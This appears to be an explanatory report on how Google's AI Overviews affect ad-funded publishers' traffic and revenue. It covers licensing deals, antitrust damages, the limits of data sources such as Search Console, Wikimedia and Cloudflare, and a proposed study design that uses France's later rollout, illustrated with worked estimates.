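USA TODAY Co.'s case against Google over its advertising auctions is set for trial in April 2027. A victory would not establish a right to payment for AI answers, but it could be worth more than any licence. American antitrust law triples the damages a jury awards, so if the jury accepted an expert's estimate of $348.9 million for one auction practice, the total would exceed $1 billion.

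### What licences pay

The largest published licence deals are small beside the publishers' other income. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI could pay its owner, News Corp, more than $250 million over five years, partly as credits for using OpenAI's technology. That is about $50 million a year, or a little over 0.5% of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $9 billion. The *Journal* also reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or 4% to 5% of the Times's 2024 advertising revenue. At People Inc., growth in licensing more than covered the fall in other digital revenue, though AI companies supplied only part of that growth.

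Google says about 400 publishers are in its AI licensing pilot for news, including the Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times. The Information and Digiday have reported that Google is also testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the amounts are not public. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that publishers with new Google deals can't opt out of AI indexing, which may weaken their bargaining position.

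The experiment gives a rough idea of what full compensation for lost advertising would cost Google. An Overview removes 0.23 clicks per search, worth about a third of a cent at 1.5 cents a visit. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If a fifth of them show an Overview, compensation would cost about $3.5 billion a year, or 1.4% of Google's annual search advertising revenue at the latest quarter's pace. This estimate is probably high, because a visit in a poorer country earns much less than 1.5 cents, and some of the lost clicks would have gone to shops and Wikipedia.

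Google could afford such a sum, but licences mostly go to publishers whose content is hard to replace. Amazon pays the Times the equivalent of 4% to 5% of the newspaper's advertising revenue. At that rate, the example site would earn $600 to $750 a month, most of the $960 that Overviews might cost it. But a site that size has no licensing department, and an AI company can usually find the same information elsewhere for free.

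## Data that would test the predictions

Any payment to publishers for lost visits depends on an estimate of how many visits they lost. The best estimates so far come from a two-week experiment and from data on an encyclopedia that carries no ads. Better data are scattered among public archives, private companies and Google's logs.

### Counting first-time advertisers

Counting the firms that advertise online for the first time would test the prediction that cheap tools bring in more advertisers. A rise in the number of ads would not confirm it by itself, because a shoe shop that goes from running two ads to 40 does not add a bidder.

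Meta's Ad Library and Google's Ads Transparency Center are public, searchable archives of the ads on their services. They are most complete for the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to keep each ad for a year after they last show it and to publish who paid for it and how many people it reached. That year has passed for ads that stopped running before the AI tools arrived, so a researcher needs copies saved at the time.

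The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to the law professor Peers in *Digital Services Act* (2026), so OpenAI will have to archive the ads it shows in the EU. But the Commission found X's ad archive deficient, and in July it gave the company six months to carry out a plan for meeting its transparency duties, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

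The main source of error is that the archives list accounts, while the prediction is about firms. A chain of 30 gyms may have 30 Facebook pages, and a shop that is new to Meta may have advertised on Google for years. Matching advertisers by the web addresses their ads link to would remove much of this error. Suppose 1,000 addresses first appear in Meta's archive in one quarter, and 700 of them are already in Google's archive or in older copies. The other 300 are probably new to online advertising. If cheap tools attract new advertisers, this number should grow over time, mostly among small firms. The method would still count a plumber who switched from newspaper ads to Instagram as a new advertiser.

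Job statistics test whether cheaper production means less work for the people who make ads. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes free monthly counts of jobs at advertising agencies and yearly estimates for each occupation. The occupation figures group copywriters with other writers and leave out the self-employed, who include many copywriters. They also combine surveys from three years, so a sudden 30% fall in copywriting jobs could look like a 10% fall in the first year.

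### Why AI-made ads are hard to identify

No public archive reliably records whether AI made an ad. Meta labels some ads that advertisers make with its own tools, but an advertiser can generate a picture elsewhere and upload a screenshot of it, which removes any hidden mark. Many ads are also only partly AI-made, such as a real photograph with a generated background. A ten-word headline is too short for detection software to judge.

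Detection errors would be tolerable if their rates stayed constant. Suppose software recognises 90% of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 10% of the others. When 30% of pictures are AI-made, it flags 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34%. Later 60% are AI-made, but the software recognises only 60% of them because pictures from newer models are harder to detect. It then flags 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 40%. The measured share has risen by only six points even though the true share has doubled.

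The EU's requirement that AI companies mark their output could help researchers identify AI-made ads if platforms kept the marks in their ad archives. Until then, it is easier to use tests that don't require knowing whether AI made each image. Platforms often release AI ad tools country by country, so a researcher can count new advertisers before and after a tool arrives and compare the change with that in countries that don't have it yet.

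### What Search Console can and cannot count

Google Search Console shows each website owner only the clicks to their own site. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a separate report on AI features in June, which at first included only impressions. The version with clicks, released in December, also has "query groups", which show the topics people searched for instead of their exact words.

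Google Search Console's AI search report has no baseline from before AI answers. Its data start on 18 May 2026, according to Durante's *AI Search Data Is Now in Google Search Console*, two years after AI Overviews launched in the US. Search Console's ordinary click totals go back further, but it keeps only 16 months of them, so site owners who never saved a copy can now see nothing from before August 2025. Those totals have also included clicks from AI Mode since June 2025, PPC Land reported.

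The counting rules can mislead too. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* explains that two links to one site in the same answer count as one impression in the chart, while the table of pages counts each page separately. If 1,000 answers each link to two pages of a site and bring 10 clicks in total, the click-through rate is 1.0% in the chart and 0.5% in the table. The table is also limited to 1,000 rows, so a publisher with 100,000 articles can see at most 1% of them there.

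The largest source of error is that Search Console records only the clicks a site received, so it can't measure how many were lost. On the sites Wilson-Beales checked, AI impressions rose on every site between two periods, and click-through rates fell on most. Both changes could happen whether Overviews were taking many readers or none.

Nobody outside Google can check its overall total either. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) makes this point about a claim by Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, that AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. The assumptions behind the estimate that compensation would cost Google $3.5 billion imply that websites lose about 4.4 billion clicks a week to Overviews, even after counting clicks on the links inside them. Fox could therefore be right even if websites are losing billions of visits.

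The UK's rules for Google should make the click data more useful. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* call for a way for publishers to identify visits from AI features and judge their quality. A publisher could then compare how much advertising revenue it earns per visitor from AI features and from ordinary search. But the CMA lets Google combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so publishers may not learn which of the two sends better visitors.

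### Public logs and audience panels

The counts in the Wikipedia study come from the Wikimedia clickstream, which anyone can download. It combines all search engines and hides any count below 10. If an article's search visits fall from 12 a month to 9, the article drops out of the data, so small losses on obscure subjects disappear. To avoid exaggerating the effect, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treated each hidden count as 10 in English and zero in the comparison language. Their results hardly changed under other assumptions. The Wikimedia Foundation also has to separate people from bots, and in 2025 it reclassified some visits it had counted as human after finding that they came from bots built to avoid detection.

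Similarweb and Comscore sell traffic estimates for almost any large site, based partly on panels of people who let a company record their browsing. The estimates are weakest for small sites. If a panel has a million members and one in 10,000 visits a particular site each month, the estimate rests on 100 people. Chance alone could then move the estimated year-on-year change by about 28% in either direction, more than the 16% fall in search clicks that the experiment implies. A panel can also shrink or close. Comscore lost $65.5 million in the third quarter of 2026 and reported weaker sales of its standard digital products (Rijo, 2026, *Comscore loses $65.5m in Q3 after $57.3m goodwill write-down*).

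Chartbeat counts traffic directly on its customers' sites, so those counts have no sampling error. But publishers choose whether to become customers, and those that close drop out of the data. Chartbeat keeps its data on individual sites private.

Browser extensions are the best source of data outside Google because they record the whole search, including whether an Overview appeared. But the people who agree to install them may not be typical. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Agarwal and Sen recruited relatively active and knowledgeable users, which may be one reason they found a larger effect than the one measured for Wikipedia. Extensions also miss most searches on phones. Britain may have a solution, because the CMA legally requires Google to provide its tool for exporting a user's own search data. Volunteers could use it to give researchers months of past searches from all their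 devices, though the data would be much less useful if it didn't record which searches showed an Overview.

### Why crawling is a poor guide to visits

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, publishes the number of pages each AI or search company's bots crawl for every visitor the company sends to a site (*The crawl-to-click gap*). Publishers often quote this ratio as a measure of fairness. In July 2025 Anthropic's bots crawled 38,000 pages per visitor. Google's ratio rose from 3.3 in January 2025 to 18 in April, then fell to 9 in July, according to Dataconomy (2025), and TechnologyChecker gives 4.9 for the third quarter of 2026.

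Google crawled 9 pages for each visit it sent to Cloudflare's sites, and later 4.9, but this ratio can't show whether visits rose or fell. Chartbeat's publishers lost 40% of their Google search traffic in the year to September 2026. If Cloudflare's sites lost as much, Google would have had to crawl about two thirds fewer pages for the ratio to fall that far. This estimate is rough because the two groups of sites differ.

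A second problem is that some visits don't show where the reader came from. When a browser follows a link, it normally tells the new site which page the visitor came from. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's links stopped passing this information, which made OpenAI's ratio look worse than Anthropic's even if readers behaved as before. Publishers should use Cloudflare's data to measure how much bots crawl and their own logs to count visits.

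### What a count of websites misses

The third prediction is that ad-funded publishing will shrink. Several sources count websites or publishing companies, and anyone can use most of them.

| Source | What it counts | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive, a monthly crawl of millions of sites | Sites that load advertising code | Leaves out sites with few Chrome users; ad code can stay on a page that earns nothing |
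| Ads.txt files, in which sites list who may sell their ad space | Sites open to programmatic advertising | Abandoned sites keep their files; subscription sites have them too |
| Common Crawl | Pages and their text | Many publishers block it |
| Domain registrations | New and lapsed web addresses | Many addresses never hold a real site |
| Company filings | Revenue, costs and sometimes staff | Small firms publish little, and failed ones stop filing |
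| Business closure statistics | Closures of firms with employees | Leave out blogs that one person runs without staff |

American closure statistics also have a break in 2022, when a new industry classification split up the category that held most internet publishers. ChatGPT appeared shortly afterward, so comparing closures before and after its release requires reconstructing the older category.

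The total number of ad-funded sites can hide the loss of sites that pay writers, because cheap AI text makes new sites easier to open. Suppose a country has 1,000 ad-funded sites, all with paid writers. If 300 close and 500 AI-written sites open, the total rises by 20% while the number of sites that pay writers falls by 30%.

A better measure would count original pages, meaning those with at least one fact, quotation, photograph or test result that no earlier page has. A researcher could draw 10,000 new pages a month from ad-funded sites, giving more weight to pages with more readers, and use search tools to look for earlier versions of their contents. A sample that size would give the share of original pages with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Multiplying that share by the number of new pages would give the total number of original pages. The main source of error is that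 invented quotations would also count as original, so a site full of fabrications would score well unless somebody fact-checked part of the sample.

The number of paid writers is harder to fake than the number of original pages if it is counted from payrolls instead of bylines, because AI-written sites can make up authors. Payroll figures miss freelancers, however, and the two measures work best together. If the number of paid writers falls while the number of original pages holds steady, AI has probably made writers more productive, and publishing hasn't shrunk in the way that should worry readers.

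### A test that uses France's late start

Google launched AI Overviews in nine European countries, including Germany, Spain and Belgium, in March 2025, 16 months before it did so in France. A study could use that gap to test the predictions.

1. Classify sites by their 2023 revenue, as ad-funded if at least two thirds came from advertising and as subscription sites if at least half came from readers. The groups have to be fixed before the launch, because a site that loses search visitors may start charging the rest.
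2. Collect each site's Google visits, revenue and original pages for the year before the launch (April 2024 to March 2025) and the year after it. Full years remove the seasonal differences that complicate the Wikipedia study.
3. Keep closed sites in the sample with zero revenue and zero pages.
4. Compare ad-funded with subscription sites in each country, then compare the early countries with France.

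The table shows invented results for revenue in the second year as a share of the first.

| | Ad-funded sites | Subscription sites | Ad-funded ÷ subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early countries | 82% | 95% | 0.863 |
| France | 90% | 97% | 0.928 |

The estimated effect is 1 − 0.863 ÷ 0.928 = 7%. Comparing ad-funded sites with subscription sites removes the effect of anything that hurts all publishers in a country, such as a recession. Comparing with France removes trends that hurt ad-funded sites everywhere, such as advertisers moving to social media. But Overviews probably take some readers from subscription sites too, and the method subtracts that loss, so 7% would underestimate the full effect. For Google visits, the fair comparison is therefore between countries only.

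A sharper check on visits would compare a French-language recipe site's clicks from Belgium, where Google showed AI Overviews, with its clicks from France, where it didn't. The articles and the language are the same for both groups. Search Console breaks down clicks by the searcher's country, but Google has deleted most of the data from that period, so the site would need to have saved its own copy.

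Large news events could distort the results, so the main sample should consist of recipe, health, travel and shopping sites. The snap election and the Paris Olympics raised French news traffic in the summer of 2024, and Germany voted in February 2025. AI Mode reached Germany and several of its neighbours in October 2025, so only the first six months can show the effect of Overviews alone. Data for the full year would show the effect of Google's AI answers in general.

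The sample has to be large because the example site would lose only 6.4% of its revenue to Overviews. If individual sites' revenue typically varies by 40% from year to year for other reasons, detecting a loss of that size takes about 1,200 sites in each of the four groups, or about 4,900 in all. Even with that many sites, something peculiar to French ad-funded sites would be mistaken for an effect of Overviews, because France is a single country.

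| Google visits | Revenue and original pages at ad-funded sites | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the early countries, then in France after July 2026 | Fall relative to subscription sites, most where search matters most | Confirms that AI answers shrink ad-funded publishing |
| Fall in the same way | Hold steady, with a margin of error that rules out a 5% fall | Refutes the prediction of shrinkage, at least for the first year |
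| Hold steady | Fall | Refutes the prediction about visits; the shrinkage has another cause |

Revenue might well fall while original pages hold steady because owners accept lower profits for a while. A one-year study would then miss the closures that follow. The researchers would need to repeat the calculation after two or three years, but by then France would no longer be a control group.

### Data that only the platforms hold

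Google could settle the question about visits by hiding Overviews from a random group of users for several months and counting their clicks. Companies routinely test features this way, and Google may well already have the results. If it hid Overviews from 500,000 people, that group would be about 1,300 times as large as the one in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. With a comparison group of the same size, the margin of error on searches per person would shrink from 17 searches to about half a search, small enough to test Google's claim that Overviews lead people to search more.

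EU law gives academics a slow route to such data. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study "systemic risks", which include harm to media pluralism. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, an account of a September conference talk, Bruns (2026) reports that researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests. As of that talk, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data. The law also doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this to offer only aggregated, ready-made datasets.

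A second EU order opens much more of Google's data, but not to researchers. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must sell anonymised records of searches, rankings and clicks to rival search engines and chatbots, at a price it has to finalise by January 2027. Buyers may use the data only to improve their search services and may not pass them on, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The data also exclude the addresses of ads and any unusually long searches. Long, specific questions are probably the most likely to trigger an Overview, so even buyers would have incomplete data. Google's earlier version was worse, with privacy filters that removed between 90% and 100% of unique searches, and it found one licensee, PPC Land reported.

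Britain has the strongest legal power to get this data, because the 2024 act behind the CMA's rules lets the regulator require a designated company to run a specified test. The CMA could order Google to hide Overviews from a random 1% of British users and report the results, but its publisher requirement doesn't include such an order.

A decisive test of the first prediction would need data on how many firms bought their first ad each quarter, how much they spent and whether they used an AI tool to make the ad. Meta and Google have all of this in their billing records. No American or European law makes them publish it, so the EU ad archives are the closest substitute.
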